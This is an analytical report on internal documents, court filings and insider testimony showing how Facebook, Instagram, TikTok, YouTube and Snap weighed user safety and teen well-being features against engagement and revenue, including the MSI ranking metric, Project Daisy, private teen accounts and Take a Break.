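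After Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were just as active on Facebook. This is strong evidence that the earlier delay had protected nothing of commercial value, but the other proposals could still have hurt the business. In 2020 users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. Even at five points each, angry reactions would have supplied less than 2% of the points from these three buttons. Comments and reshares were much more important to MSI, so reducing their weight was likely to hurt the business more.

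### Facebook's reply

When the Journal published its findings, Facebook spokesman Andy Stone said, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," and pointed to research showing that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. In a statement to FOX Business (*Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*), the company added that MSI was meant to improve people's experience by encouraging conversations between family and friends. It said research showed that such contact was better for well-being than the alternative.

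Facebook's staff said the ranking gave publishers and parties a reason to post angrier material. That could be true even if polarisation had many older causes, so the historical point is fair but doesn't rebut their claim. The well-being argument is incomplete too. Contact with friends may well be good for people, but the formula also gave points for arguments between strangers.

Backstrom came closer to addressing the staff's complaint. He said people will exploit any optimisation to some extent, and that Facebook has an integrity team to find and limit the damage. This division of labour is reasonable if the team can get its remedies approved, but in this case it needed permission to reduce a metric that other teams were trying to raise.

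### How much the documents can prove

Nobody seriously disputes that the documents are authentic. Stone himself described some of them as "working documents from years ago". But they are a selection, because Haugen chose what to copy. *Facebook Whistleblower Files Disclosures with SEC* (Hendrix, 2021) reports that the disclosures supported allegations that Facebook had misled investors. Documents in which staff criticised the company were more useful for that purpose than routine reports of successful launches. Gizmodo, which later published many of the papers, withheld two parts of a series explaining MSI because they contained sensitive information.

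The papers also mix formal research with casual remarks. Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* interviews a former integrity employee who said many of the papers were posts and comment threads on an internal network where anyone could write about anything. Most commenters had no part in the decisions. Because the published versions leave out names and job titles, readers often can't tell an expert from a bystander.

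Facebook staff disagreed about ranking and about anger. One called anger a "core human emotion", and another argued that posts that provoke it might be essential to protest movements against corrupt regimes. *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) describes a 2018 presentation in which an employee argued that ranking increased use but encouraged shallower friendships. Colleagues objected in the comments. A quotation from one employee therefore doesn't show that the company had accepted that employee's view.

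The largest gap in the leaked documents is the reasoning behind refusals. A team that wants approval writes down its data and reasoning, while an executive can reject the idea in a sentence. Zuckerberg's condition about MSI survives only in Stepanov's account. At the same meeting, employees proposed demoting pages that built an audience by copying posts that had already gone viral. These pages accounted for 64% of misinformation views on pages but only 19% of all page views. TIME's *Facebook Employees Found a Simple Way To Tackle Misinformation* reports that the team put the work aside after Zuckerberg's feedback, in favour of projects with a "clearer integrity impact". Stone said that researchers did pursue the idea and that their first results showed no significant effect. Protecting engagement doesn't explain this decision well, because the team expected no loss of visits or likes, and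 Zuckerberg approved several of its other suggestions.

### Control over the weights and willingness to change them

Facebook could change its weights quickly. It had given live video up to 600 times the usual weight to encourage people to use the format, which helped some low-quality videos spread extremely fast. Facebook capped the multiplier at 60 immediately after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021.

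Facebook could not fully control the results. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that ranking scores had no upper limit. A typical post scored a few hundred points, but some scored as much as a billion. Facebook halved the scores of posts it considered harmful. This moved ordinary posts down the feed, but a post with a billion points still had 500 million and stayed at the top. Engineers could fix this design fault by capping scores or subtracting a larger amount, but it was harder to predict how publishers and political parties would respond to new weights. James Barnes, a former employee, said the platform had become so complex that the company didn't understand how the change might backfire.

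MSI, which Facebook had justified as a remedy for passive viewing, became an obstacle to the goal that Zuckerberg had announced. *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) describes a test in which a researcher turned off video autoplay in the feed to encourage people to write more original posts. The researcher thought the change might be good for well-being but would be hard to introduce widely, because MSI and long sessions would immediately fall.

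Fear of political attack stopped other changes. According to an internal post from August 2019, Facebook abandoned an update favouring trusted news sources because it expected accusations of bias against conservatives. Public policy staff usually reviewed significant ranking changes, according to another internal note. Facebook has denied withholding changes because of their effect on any one party. If the internal accounts are right, a different target metric wouldn't have been enough to get these changes approved.

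Facebook eventually went further than Zuckerberg had been willing to go in 2020. Ravi Iyer, who worked on these problems at Meta for more than four years, and his co-author Schroeder write in *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* (2023) that Facebook later reduced the effect of comments and shares on the ranking of all content, after internal studies linked such changes to fewer reports of bullying and fewer views of misinformation and violent images. They don't say how much this reduced engagement, so it is unclear whether the company had become willing to accept a larger loss or had found that the loss was small.

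## Court-disclosed documents on teen safety at Instagram

Lawsuits over teenagers' use of social media have made public another large set of internal documents, most of them about Instagram. For several decisions, these documents include the company's own estimate of how much a safety change would reduce engagement or revenue. The Facebook papers often lack such estimates.

Many of the documents come from *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief in which six US school districts argue that their claims against Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube should go to trial. The brief's explanations of why a company did something are the lawyers' allegations. It also quotes exhibits such as internal emails, chats and slides, often only a sentence or less, and passages the lawyers chose from sworn pretrial depositions. A Meta spokesperson told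 Scripps News that the allegations "rely on cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions".

In a related case, 29 states accuse Meta of misleading the public and designing features that harm young users. In June 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the case before trial. *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes numerous disputes of fact but doesn't resolve them. At that stage, a judge has to read the evidence in the way most favourable to the side opposing the motion, here the states. Several current and former Instagram employees testified before a jury in August.

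### Project Daisy

Project Daisy hid the number of likes on a post from everyone except its author. Instagram hoped this would make posting less stressful for teenagers and reduce negative social comparison, which means feeling worse about oneself after looking at other people's posts. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, a Harvard discussion paper based on the files Haugen leaked, says staff also wanted to show that the company "cares about wellbeing". The paper's account of the project doesn't depend on the districts' lawyers.

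The company tested the change on Instagram and, less extensively, on Facebook users in Australia. The figures in brackets are margins of error.

| Change during the test | Instagram | Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −1.0% (±0.9) | −0.23% (±2.29) |
| Ads shown in the feed | −0.06% (±0.19) | −0.29% (±0.27) |
| Clicks on ads | −0.92% (±0.30) | −0.43% (±0.31) |

The 1% loss on Instagram could therefore have been between 0.1% and 1.9%. People saw about as many ads as before but clicked on fewer of them. An exhibit in the districts' brief gives the same estimate for advertising revenue and a 0.29% fall in time spent.

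The benefit was harder to establish. Users cared less about likes when the counts were hidden, and some told researchers that the change was good for them and for others. They also found it harder to spot popular posts. One said he would scroll past a meme unless he could see that 100,000 people had liked it. On Facebook, teenagers worried less about being judged, but older users' concern about receiving likes didn't fall. The fall in negative social comparison mentioned earlier was only about 2%.

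The research team recommended releasing Daisy on Instagram from 3 March 2020 and dropping it on Facebook, where likes were "not a top concern for people". But the team warned that its findings did not strongly support a release, and called releasing it "a judgment call". The districts' lawyers leave out this warning and quote employees who were more enthusiastic, including one who described Daisy as a rare change that could improve well-being for almost everyone. The omission partly supports Meta's complaint about selective quotation.

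Instagram did not release the feature in March. A later internal document weighed a launch with further research against blocking it for missing commercial targets, including revenue. Mark Zuckerberg wrote that he was "unconvinced" that a full release would be positive, and another exhibit records that Instagram would need stronger evidence than it had brought to a February review with him. The districts allege that Meta retreated because the feature was, in an employee's words, "pretty negative to FB metrics". The exhibits support a weaker claim, that the commercial loss counted against a change whose benefits were modest and uncertain. (They don't record what Zuckerberg would have decided if the revenue figure had been zero.)

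In May 2021 Instagram released Daisy as an optional setting. It said that hiding like counts had helped some people and annoyed others, so it was "giving you a choice". According to the exhibits, 0.72% of users chose to hide likes after the launch, and 3.48% of young users did so between January 2023 and March 2025.

The company could have compromised by hiding likes by default only for teenagers, who made up about 5% of Facebook's users. If they brought in an average amount of advertising revenue and the loss among them matched Instagram's 1%, this would have cost Facebook about 0.05% of its revenue. The Harvard paper criticises the company for abandoning the Facebook version even though teenagers there had responded much as they did on Instagram.

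### Private accounts for teenagers

Strangers can see the posts of a public Instagram account and follow it without permission. In late 2019 a Meta researcher interviewed users in Los Angeles, many of whom described upsetting messages from people they didn't know. Almost all thought that younger and new users should start with a private account. The researcher recommended this for all teenagers, along with limits on who could tag them, mention them or add them to group messages.

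Before deciding, the company asked its growth team how the change would affect engagement. The estimates date from several points in 2020, and the evidence for them differs.

| Estimate | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Loss of 1.5 million monthly active teenagers a year | Deposition testimony about the growth team's analysis |
| 2.2% fewer teenagers using the app daily after five years | Internal document from August 2020, and testimony |
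| 5.4 million unwanted interactions prevented per day in direct messages | Internal slide, and testimony |
| 1.9 billion unwanted interactions during a year's delay | The districts' own multiplication |

On these figures, private accounts would have prevented roughly 1,300 unwanted interactions over a year for every monthly user Instagram would have lost. The ratio is only a rough guide, because both estimates are forecasts and an unwanted interaction can be anything from spam to a sexual approach by an adult. The districts' brief first calls the 5.4 million only "unwanted interactions", but when it multiplies that number by 365, it calls them all contacts between adults and minors.

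In April 2020 the company told its well-being researchers that it would "not create any new default interaction settings for private accounts". The brief attributes the decision to unnamed "leadership". Researchers then wrote a note defending the existing settings. They argued that new users also make good connections with people they don't know, and mentioned in passing that stricter settings would significantly affect growth. The districts allege that leadership had asked for this justification after deciding, and they quote a request for "a story that frames our decision that we've already made".

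When the question came up again in August, the policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams all recommended "Launch Now". Only the growth team recommended against launching, citing the 2.2% loss, and Meta didn't launch. The "growth impact was too high", according to another document. This is the clearest of the four cases because the exhibits record each team's position as well as the outcome.

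Meta released a weaker version in 2021. New users under 16 saw a screen that asked whether they wanted a public or a private account, with "private" already selected. Vaishnavi Jayakumar, Instagram's former head of safety and well-being, testified that this was less protective than making accounts private by default, and that Meta chose it because of concerns about growth. Meta had also announced that March that adults could no longer send direct messages to teenagers who didn't follow them.

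One employee complained in an internal message that the private-account screen had "no detectable benefit on integrity metrics" and was very bad for teen engagement. The version Meta released may have been too weak to help, or the forecast of 5.4 million may have been too optimistic. There was still much harm to prevent, since 13% of users aged 13 to 15 in a July 2021 survey said they had received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram in the previous week.

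The restriction on messages also failed. In February 2022 staff found that adults were still reaching teenagers they had no connection with, and that half of all message requests to teenagers came from adults. The restriction didn't cover people whose age Instagram couldn't predict, and it let through some senders who gave no age or claimed to be teenagers. By an internal estimate, 30 to 40% of teenagers were registered as over 18, so making teenagers' accounts private by default would have missed them too. Better age checks could have reduced that number, but the districts also cite documents in which executives decided against building or improving them.

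Meta announced Teen Accounts in September 2024 and had applied private settings to new and existing teenage users by the end of that year. Its spokesperson cites the programme as one of the "real changes to protect teens" it has made over more than a decade. But the programme came five years after the Los Angeles interviews and after the lawsuits had begun. The districts could not obtain enough documents before the deadline to judge how well Teen Accounts works, so it is unclear whether Meta had become willing to accept the loss it forecast in 2020 or had found that the loss would be smaller.

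### Take a Break

Until 2021, Instagram's main measure against excessive use was a page that showed people how much time they had spent in the app. In March 2020, employees found that the totals were wrong. They considered removing the page but feared losing credibility with the outside groups they worked with on mental health, and Meta left it up.

Take a Break, which Instagram launched in December 2021, reminds people to stop scrolling after a set time. The team that built it expected few people to find it in the settings and wanted to test turning it on automatically for new teenage users. According to an exhibit, the team couldn't run that test because of a "one-way door" principle. A former employee explained in a deposition that a one-way door was a feature that would be hard to withdraw after launch because doing so would look bad. According to a planning document, the team would disregard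 versions that caused "material ecosystem regressions", which the districts interpret as losses of growth, engagement or revenue.

The optional version easily met this condition. Staff forecast that it would not affect time spent or revenue, and expected more than 99% of teenagers not to use it. Take a Break might not have done much good as a default either, since people can ignore a reminder, but Meta had no test results for a default version because the rule had prevented the test.

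The day before Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified to Congress in December 2021, the company published a post under his name saying that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on. SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool* reports that adoption was 1.8%, according to internal documents shown to the jury in August 2026. Both figures can be true. Of every 1,000 teenagers, about 18 would have turned the reminders on, at least 16 of those would have kept them on, and about 982 would never have used them.

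Other evidence gives even lower adoption figures for Take a Break, about 0.2% in the trial testimony cited earlier and 0.45% in an exhibit in the districts' brief. The published accounts don't explain the differences. Some figures may count everyone who ever switched the tool on, and others only those using it at a particular time. They may also cover different age groups and dates. The discrepancy is larger for Quiet Mode, which silences notifications at night, with 0.26% in the brief and 8.7% in the documents shown to the jury. Even the highest figure for Take a Break means that fewer than one teenager in fifty used it, so the discrepancy hardly matters there. It matters more for Quiet Mode, since 8.7% of teenagers would be a large number of people.

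Mosseri testified that Take a Break "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped", according to The Next Web's *Adam Mosseri testified that Instagram's Take a Break feature helped less*. He conceded that Meta had not disclosed the low adoption rate, but said that use had since improved significantly and that Instagram now turns the tool on by default in Teen Accounts. Francesco Fogu, a director of product design at Instagram, said he hadn't known the adoption figures but that the company "knew adoption rates would be lower" without the kind of default that Volichenko's well-being team had wanted.

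In Meta's wider defence, its lawyers argued that the science of social media addiction is uncertain at best, and that the standard manuals of mental disorders don't list the condition. The court answered that the claim "our products are not addictive" could mislead an ordinary person whether or not a diagnosis exists. Uncertainty about addiction is a reasonable argument against some of the states' claims, but it is a poor reason not to test a reminder, because a test would have reduced the uncertainty. Zuckerberg agreed in his deposition that Meta knew "problematic use" was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users.

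### Goals for time spent

Zuckerberg confirmed in the same deposition that he had told Congress three times that Meta does not give its teams goals to increase the time people spend on its platforms. The districts call this a lie and cite internal documents.

| Year | What the document contains | Support in the brief |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Goal of raising time spent by 5% in half a year, including on Instagram | Exhibit |
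| 2016 | Goal of raising time spent by 12% | Exhibit, confirmed by Zuckerberg under oath |
| 2017 | Instagram goals for the second half, including 28 minutes of time spent | Exhibit |
| 2019 | Facebook's time per daily user "ahead of H1 goal" | Exhibit |
| 2023 to 2026 | Instagram rising from 40 to 46 minutes per daily user | Exhibit, which the districts describe as targets |

The documents from 2014 to 2017 prove that goals for time spent once existed. The company may have dropped them later, and in January 2018 Zuckerberg announced a ranking change that he expected to reduce time on Facebook. The 2019 document is harder to reconcile with that explanation because, a year after the change, it still mentions a goal for time spent. The few words quoted don't make clear whether a product team had to meet that goal.

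The 2026 usage figure must have been a forecast or a target, because the districts cited the document in November 2025. TechCrunch's *Instagram tracked growing usage while targeting teens, lawyers argue* presents it as part of a record of growing use, with people spending 40 minutes a day on Instagram in 2023 and 46 in 2026. The full entry is "40 minutes per DAU * 1.5B DAU", where DAU means daily active users, rising to 46 minutes and 1.95 billion users. Total viewing would grow from 60 billion to about 90 billion minutes a day. Time per user would grow by 15% and the number of users by 30%, so most of the increase would come from adding users.

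Companies forecast usage so they can buy servers and sell advertising, and an executive could give a forecast of this kind without making it a target for any team. Time can also be a rough proxy for value, since people tend to spend longer on an app they find useful. But time was still important to how the company judged its products, even if no team had an explicit quota of minutes. Mosseri described a "stretch goal" of getting on track to pass TikTok in time spent worldwide, and an expert whom Meta hired and later withdrew agreed that Facebook seemed to be measuring business value in late 2023 by "revenue weighted time spent".

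One employee wrote in a document that the court quotes, "I worry that driving sessions incentivizes us to make our product more addictive."

The brief also describes a guardrail that let changes to Meta's ranking algorithm worsen a safety measure by up to 0.24% for teenagers, but by only 0.1% for users in general. The districts present this as shocking, and Meta's former expert conceded that one could plausibly read it as giving teenagers too little protection. The limit for teenagers may be looser because test results for small groups are noisier and the team wanted to avoid false alarms. If teenagers were about a sixth of the people in a test, their results would have about 2.4 times the margin of error of the results for all users, which is the ratio between the two limits. Even so, such a rule lets through larger harms to a minority than to everyone else. Meta could have avoided that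 by running its tests for longer or including more teenagers in them.

### TikTok, YouTube and Snap

The districts' brief contains comparable material on the other companies, though the public version omits many of TikTok's numbers. TikTok set a limit on how much its screen-time tools could reduce use. One product document states, "Our goal is not to reduce time spent," and TikTok intended the tools to improve the app's image and bring people back. When use dropped, executives asked by how much. An internal comment warned that "even a few minutes fewer means fewer ads".

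In late 2022 TikTok's safety team proposed a hard cap on teenagers' daily use. The government relations team preferred a default limit that teenagers could turn off. In 2023 TikTok introduced a 60-minute limit that teenagers could extend by entering a four-digit code. In TikTok's focus groups, half of the teenagers had asked for limits they couldn't simply ignore. Minors' average session length did not fall in the company's tests of its screen-time tools.

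ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, had already built stricter controls for Douyin, the Chinese version of the app. By 2021, verified Douyin users under 14 were limited to 40 minutes a day and had no access between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. A TikTok witness testified that nothing prevented ByteDance from offering the same features in the United States. This is strong evidence that technical difficulty wasn't what kept the limits out of TikTok. But Douyin also checks minors' real names, while TikTok in the United States relied on the birthdate a user typed in, so the same limits would have been easier to evade there.

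In 2015 YouTube introduced autoplay, which starts another video when one ends, and switched it on for everyone because it expected more watch time. Soon afterwards YouTube credited the feature with 16% of watch time on desktop computers, and a 2016 presentation to executives called it "the single most impactful launch in YouTube history". YouTube nevertheless switched autoplay off by default for users aged 13 to 17 in 2021. It may have lost much less than 16% of those users' viewing, since many would have chosen another video anyway. The new default also applied only to teenagers who had logged in and given their real age, and by YouTube's account most hadn't given it.

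Snap's clearest trade-off concerned children under 13, whom its terms exclude. A child who entered an age below 13 could immediately try again on the same phone with a different birthdate. Product teams considered temporarily locking out such devices but decided against it. Jennifer Stout, a senior vice-president, wrote that lockouts would have a "material impact to user acquisition and growth".

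In 2022, Snap introduced Family Center, which lets parents see who their children's contacts are. According to an internal message, its main purpose was to have "a feature we can point regulators, interested parents ...". Only 0.33% of teenage users have used it. These documents suggest that weak optional tools were not unique to Meta, and that companies sometimes built them for an audience other than the people meant to use them.

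The other companies also dispute the districts' account. Snap told Scripps News that the allegations "fundamentally misrepresent our platform", which opens to a camera instead of a feed and has no public likes. Google said that the lawsuits are wrong about how YouTube works and pointed to safety tools it had developed with experts. Some of the brief's numbers need checking. According to the brief, Snap deleted 0.00005% of the accounts it had identified as belonging to children under 13 in December 2021. But the brief's own figures, 2,430 deletions out of 43 million accounts, give about 0.006%, which is about a hundred times higher but still tiny.

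## What insiders say about how decisions were made

Internal documents often record that a company rejected a change, but not who had the power to reject it or what that person stood to lose. Employees and executives have provided some of this information in court, before the US Senate and in interviews. All but one of the people in this table worked at Meta, which was called Facebook until 2021.

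| Speaker | Position | Time at the company | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| George Volichenko | Data scientist on Instagram's well-being team | 2016 to 2018, April 2022 to February 2023 | Under oath, 2026 |
| Arturo Béjar | Engineering director, later a contractor on safety | 2009 to 2015, 2019 to 2021 | Under oath, 2026 |
| Frances Haugen | Product manager | 2019 to 2021 | Under oath, 2021 |
| Matt Motyl | Senior researcher who ran ranking experiments | 2019 to 2023 | Interview, 2026 |
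| Brandon Silverman | Creator of CrowdTangle, a monitoring tool Facebook bought | From 2016 | Interview, 2026 |
| Ruofan Ding | Machine-learning engineer at TikTok | 2020 to 2024 | Interview, 2026 |
| Francesco Fogu | Instagram's director of product design | Still employed when he testified | Under oath, 2026 |
| Adam Mosseri | Head of Instagram since 2018 | Since 2008 | Under oath, 2026 |

The sworn testimony from 2026 comes from the states' case against Meta in Oakland, California. Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures* reports that the trial ended when Meta settled without admitting wrongdoing. So neither the judge nor the jury decided which witnesses to believe.

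### Who could approve a safety change

Volichenko testified that he was unhappy with the "limited freedom" his team had to devise, test and launch features that would help teenagers. The best-known example is the rejected proposal to turn on break reminders automatically. To explain managers' reluctance, he said staff feared a large fall in the metrics because several levels of leadership would have had to report it to their superiors and explain it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*).

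A chain of approvals like this can stop a proposal even if nobody in it is especially hostile. If four managers each have an 80% chance of approving a change (an invented figure) and decide independently, the change has a 41% chance of getting through. People can also block a change because they fear a loss that nobody has measured yet, as seems to have happened with the reminders.

Volichenko's most damaging claim is that when he raised the low use of his team's safety tools, his manager told him not to worry because the team existed to protect the company in upcoming lawsuits. Reports differ on whether the manager said the team existed "partially" for this purpose (Platformer, quoting Bloomberg) or "primarily" (ABC7 San Francisco's *Instagram chief takes the stand in a trial pitting Meta against states*, 2026). The claim rests on Volichenko's memory alone of a conversation more than three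 years earlier, and he left Meta because he felt the company didn't share his values. But he also said the team's limited power and the guidance it got from leadership were consistent with the remark.

The jury also saw a document stating that Meta sometimes accepts a fine instead of complying with a regulation, and sometimes complies "in the most minimal or literal way possible". Fogu said he didn't remember whether he had written those words. They would be consistent with the well-being team having been set up for legal protection, but they don't mention the team.

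Motyl, one of more than a dozen insiders who spoke to the BBC for an investigation by Marianna Spring and Mike Radford, described a similar imbalance on Instagram's Reels. He said safety staff needed the agreement of the teams in charge of Reels to introduce a protective feature, and that those teams had reasons to refuse because toxic posts attract more engagement. An internal study he shared found 75% more bullying and harassment in comments on Reels than in comments elsewhere on Instagram. The study supports his claim that Reels had a safety problem, but not his explanation of why proposals failed. The 2020 decision on private accounts for teenagers is better evidence for that explanation, because only the growth team opposed a launch and Meta didn't launch.

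Product teams also had an advantage in staffing. The BBC reports that Meta assigned 700 people to expand Reels but refused safety teams two child protection specialists and ten more people for election integrity. Silverman recalled hearing another team announce its 700 posts while safety teams struggled to get approval for a few. The BBC attributes the account of the refusals to an unnamed former senior employee, who may be Silverman himself, so these numbers could all come from one person. A new product also needs more engineers than a specialised safety team, which makes the raw comparison less striking.

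An anonymous former engineer, whom the BBC calls Tim, said that executives sometimes intervened directly. He said his team had been reducing "borderline" content, which is harmful but legal, until a senior vice-president, who he believed reported directly to Mark Zuckerberg, decided to end the work. Nobody else in the report confirms who made the decision. Meta denied that it deliberately amplifies harmful content for financial gain, but that doesn't quite answer Tim, because he described the company lifting a restriction.

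Even senior staff sometimes struggled to get problems fixed. *TikTok staff raised child safety alarms* (McQue, 2026) describes court records in which employees warned that minors were appearing in sexual content that viewers could pay to see, and that under-18s had found ways to stop parents from reviewing their activity. One executive wrote of "fighting about fixing this for months" with colleagues who didn't think the harms were severe enough. Because this message was written at the time, it is better evidence than a later recollection. It also suggests a different obstacle, since people who disagree about how serious a harm is can reject a remedy even if it has no downside for the company.

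Ding, who helped build TikTok's recommendation engine, said its engineers saw each post as "just an ID" and relied on other teams to remove harmful ones. Under the division of labour he described, nobody needed to overrule the safety staff. He compared his team to the people responsible for a car's acceleration, who expect the braking team to do its job. But TikTok was changing its algorithm almost every week, and he began to see more borderline posts that appeared only after users had been watching for some time.

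Ding also said that engineers had "no control of the deep-learning algorithm in itself". He was well placed to judge this technical claim, and it is plausible if he meant that engineers can't say in advance which posts a neural network will favour. That wouldn't mean they can't change what the network predicts, how much each prediction counts, or which posts are eligible. His car analogy also doesn't address who tests the acceleration and the brakes together.

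A current member of TikTok's trust and safety staff, whom the BBC calls Nick, said managers told his team to keep handling some trivial complaints from politicians ahead of reports involving teenagers. The BBC saw the rankings on his screen. In one case, a complaint from a politician who had been compared to a chicken ranked above a 17-year-old's report of bullying and impersonation. TikTok answered that dedicated teams handle child safety in parallel, so a low rank in one queue doesn't mean nobody else is acting. Nick said TikTok wanted good relations with governments to avoid regulation, but this is his own interpretation.

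### What staff were rewarded for

Béjar told the Oakland jury that performance reviews and pay for people working on user-facing products depended mostly on how many users those products had and how long they stayed. "In that context, safety was an afterthought," he said, as Ortutay (2026), in *Former Meta engineer says Instagram took a 'don't ask, don't tell' approach*, reports. He also testified that Instagram had no goals or metrics for checking the ages of users it suspected were under 13, although Meta had one of the world's most sophisticated systems for detecting fake accounts. (Detecting a fake account and estimating a child's age are different problems, but a team without a goal for the second has little reason to work on it.)

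Béjar held a senior post for six years, so he probably knew how managers judged and paid their staff. His account of his second period is weaker evidence about pay, because he was then a contractor. He also has a personal stake, since his testimony includes his daughter's experiences on Instagram, according to The Irish Times' *Ex-Meta staffer testifies daughter, 14, was prey on Instagram* (2026). This could make him judge the company's motives more harshly, but it gives him no obvious reason to misremember what was on a review form.

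Other evidence, including Zuckerberg's admission that Facebook had a time-spent goal in 2016, supports part of what he said. Motyl and Volichenko, who both worked at Meta after Béjar's second period there began, described colleagues who stood to lose if engagement fell, but neither described a formula that linked bonuses to time spent. A manager's fear of having to explain bad numbers could affect decisions in a similar way to a bonus, but a regulator reviewing pay policies would be less likely to find it.

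Haugen gave a more impersonal account to a US Senate subcommittee in October 2021. She said that Facebook was a flat organisation in which no single person was responsible, and that "the metrics make the decision." But she also said that leaving decisions to metrics was itself a decision, and that Zuckerberg was responsible for it. Facebook replied that she had worked there for less than two years, had nobody reporting to her and had never attended a decision-making meeting with top executives. These are good reasons to be cautious about what she says executives thought, but they matter less for her description of how ordinary product teams worked, because she was on one.

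Haugen's and Tim's accounts suggest different remedies. If decisions are based on metrics, a new target metric could change many of them at once without an argument over each one. If a senior vice-president can end a team's work, the new metric will last only as long as that person supports it. Both metrics and executives played a part in the history of meaningful social interactions (MSI), since staff judged changes by the metric and Zuckerberg required that changes not reduce it much.

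Managers may also have rewarded engagement because they believed it was good for users. The Integrity Institute's finding that people with engagement-ranked feeds keep coming back for longer gives that belief some support. Béjar's testimony describes what the company rewarded, not whether the people who designed the rewards saw any conflict with safety. If they believed that engagement measured users' well-being, they had reason to test that belief, but several insiders say the company became less willing to do so.

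### Project Mercury and the limits on research

Facebook started an internal study called Project Mercury in 2019. According to Morris, in *Allegations against Meta*, it was meant to explore how the company's apps affected polarisation, news habits, well-being and everyday social contact. In 2020 the company's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to test what happened when people stopped using Facebook. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) quotes internal documents reporting that people who stopped for a week felt less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.

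School districts suing Meta allege that it called off further work on a study and told staff that the results had been tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company. Some staff disagreed. One wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Another asked whether Meta risked looking like the cigarette makers that had hidden evidence of harm, according to Firstpost. The districts' lawyers chose these extracts, which don't show who stopped the work.

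Meta says it stopped the Mercury study because the method was flawed. Legal Reader reports that a Meta spokesman described the study as a pilot whose results reflected what participants expected. The objection is reasonable, because people know when they have quit Facebook, and those who have read that it is harmful may report feeling better for that reason alone.

But Meta could have tested this explanation. Researchers could ask people what they expect before randomly choosing who quits, then see whether only those who expected a benefit improve. If people who expected a benefit improved by 4 points and those who expected none improved by 3 (invented numbers), expectations would explain little of the effect. If the second group didn't improve at all, Meta's explanation would be much more plausible. Whatever its reason for ending the work, Meta was left without an answer.

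Mercury studied quitting Facebook altogether, so engineers couldn't have learned from even a sound result which part of the ranking to change. The project is still relevant because launch reviewers need some measure of a change's benefit to users if they are to weigh it against a loss of engagement. In the same year, Meta also paid for the outside election experiments described earlier and gave up the right to approve the main paper, so it was willing to fund some research whose results it couldn't control.

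Employees' access to research shrank after Haugen's leak. Platformer writes that Meta "dramatically curtailed" internal research and data sharing. Mosseri confirmed part of this under oath, testifying that Instagram had moved sensitive research on teenagers into a single team and reduced access to it across the company, The Jerusalem Post reports. The reduced access is among the best-supported claims about information at Meta, because a serving executive conceded it. Protecting data about minors and preventing another leak are both plausible reasons for the restriction, but it makes an engineer who tunes a feed less likely to come across evidence that the feed does harm.

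At a Senate hearing in September 2025, two former Meta researchers alleged that the company had suppressed their research on children's safety. Cayce Savage had worked there from 2019 to 2023, and Jason Sattizahn had left in 2024 after six years. Sattizahn said Meta had chosen to "bury evidence of users' negative experiences", according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta ‘Consistently’ Ignores Child Safety, Whistleblowers Testify* (2025). Both researchers knew firsthand what happened to their own work, but were less well placed to know whether executives had legitimate reasons to restrict it.

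Brian Boland, a Facebook vice-president whose responsibilities included CrowdTangle, made a similar complaint after leaving in 2020. He told The New York Times in 2021 that the company's most senior leaders didn't want to invest in understanding the effects of its core products. Silverman remembered that the leadership was "genuinely introspective" about toxic content early on, then grew more defensive. The two men worked closely together, so their accounts aren't fully independent.

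### What Mosseri was allowed to see

In July 2023 Instagram designers prepared a presentation on teenagers' safety for the app's leaders. It showed that the audience for content about suicide, self-injury and eating disorders was 2.5 times bigger among teenagers than among adults, and that teenagers saw content the app wasn't supposed to recommend to them at 1.5 times the adult rate. Engadget's *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'* reports that a company lawyer told the staff to remove these figures to "limit" Mosseri's "exposure to this information".

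Mosseri testified that the instruction was "news to me" and that he had never encouraged anyone to bring him less information. Internal messages in evidence mentioned his "litigation exposure", according to NPR's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026). This suggests a legal motive for the instruction, because a plaintiff can use a slide to prove what an executive knew. Mosseri thought lawyers reviewed such material for accuracy, but agreed that a lawyer would be less qualified than a product designer to design a product.

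Fogu said he had never before been told to hide data from leadership, but that he was eventually allowed to present these figures orally. They also remained in reports linked from the slides, and he told Meta's lawyer that the 1.5 figure appeared on another slide. The instruction may therefore have affected the written record more than what Mosseri learned. Mosseri's reply was about the instruction to remove the figures, so it doesn't show whether he knew them.

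The evidence for the instruction is strong, because the jury saw the messages and Fogu confirmed that data had been removed. It is weaker for the claim that senior leaders' ignorance prevented safety changes, because Fogu called the presentation the "catalyst" for Teen Accounts when Meta's lawyer questioned him. He still works for Meta and has a reason to defend the project, but he also gave testimony that embarrassed the company, which makes him more believable than a witness who only helped one side.

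Executives can also lack information without anyone hiding it. When the judge asked Fogu for the highest share of teenagers who had ever used the break reminders, he couldn't tell her. "I do not read data," he said, adding that he trusted his team to do it. The designer of a safety tool may therefore not know how few people use it, and a safety team that wants the default changed has to persuade someone who hasn't seen the data showing the problem.

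### People who defend the process

Mosseri's main defence was that critics pick out single failures from a long list of safety measures. He told the court there were "no silver bullets" and that the company had to do many things that add up. This is a fair warning against judging Instagram by one tool, because lawyers choose exhibits that help their case, and features that work produce few angry emails to quote.

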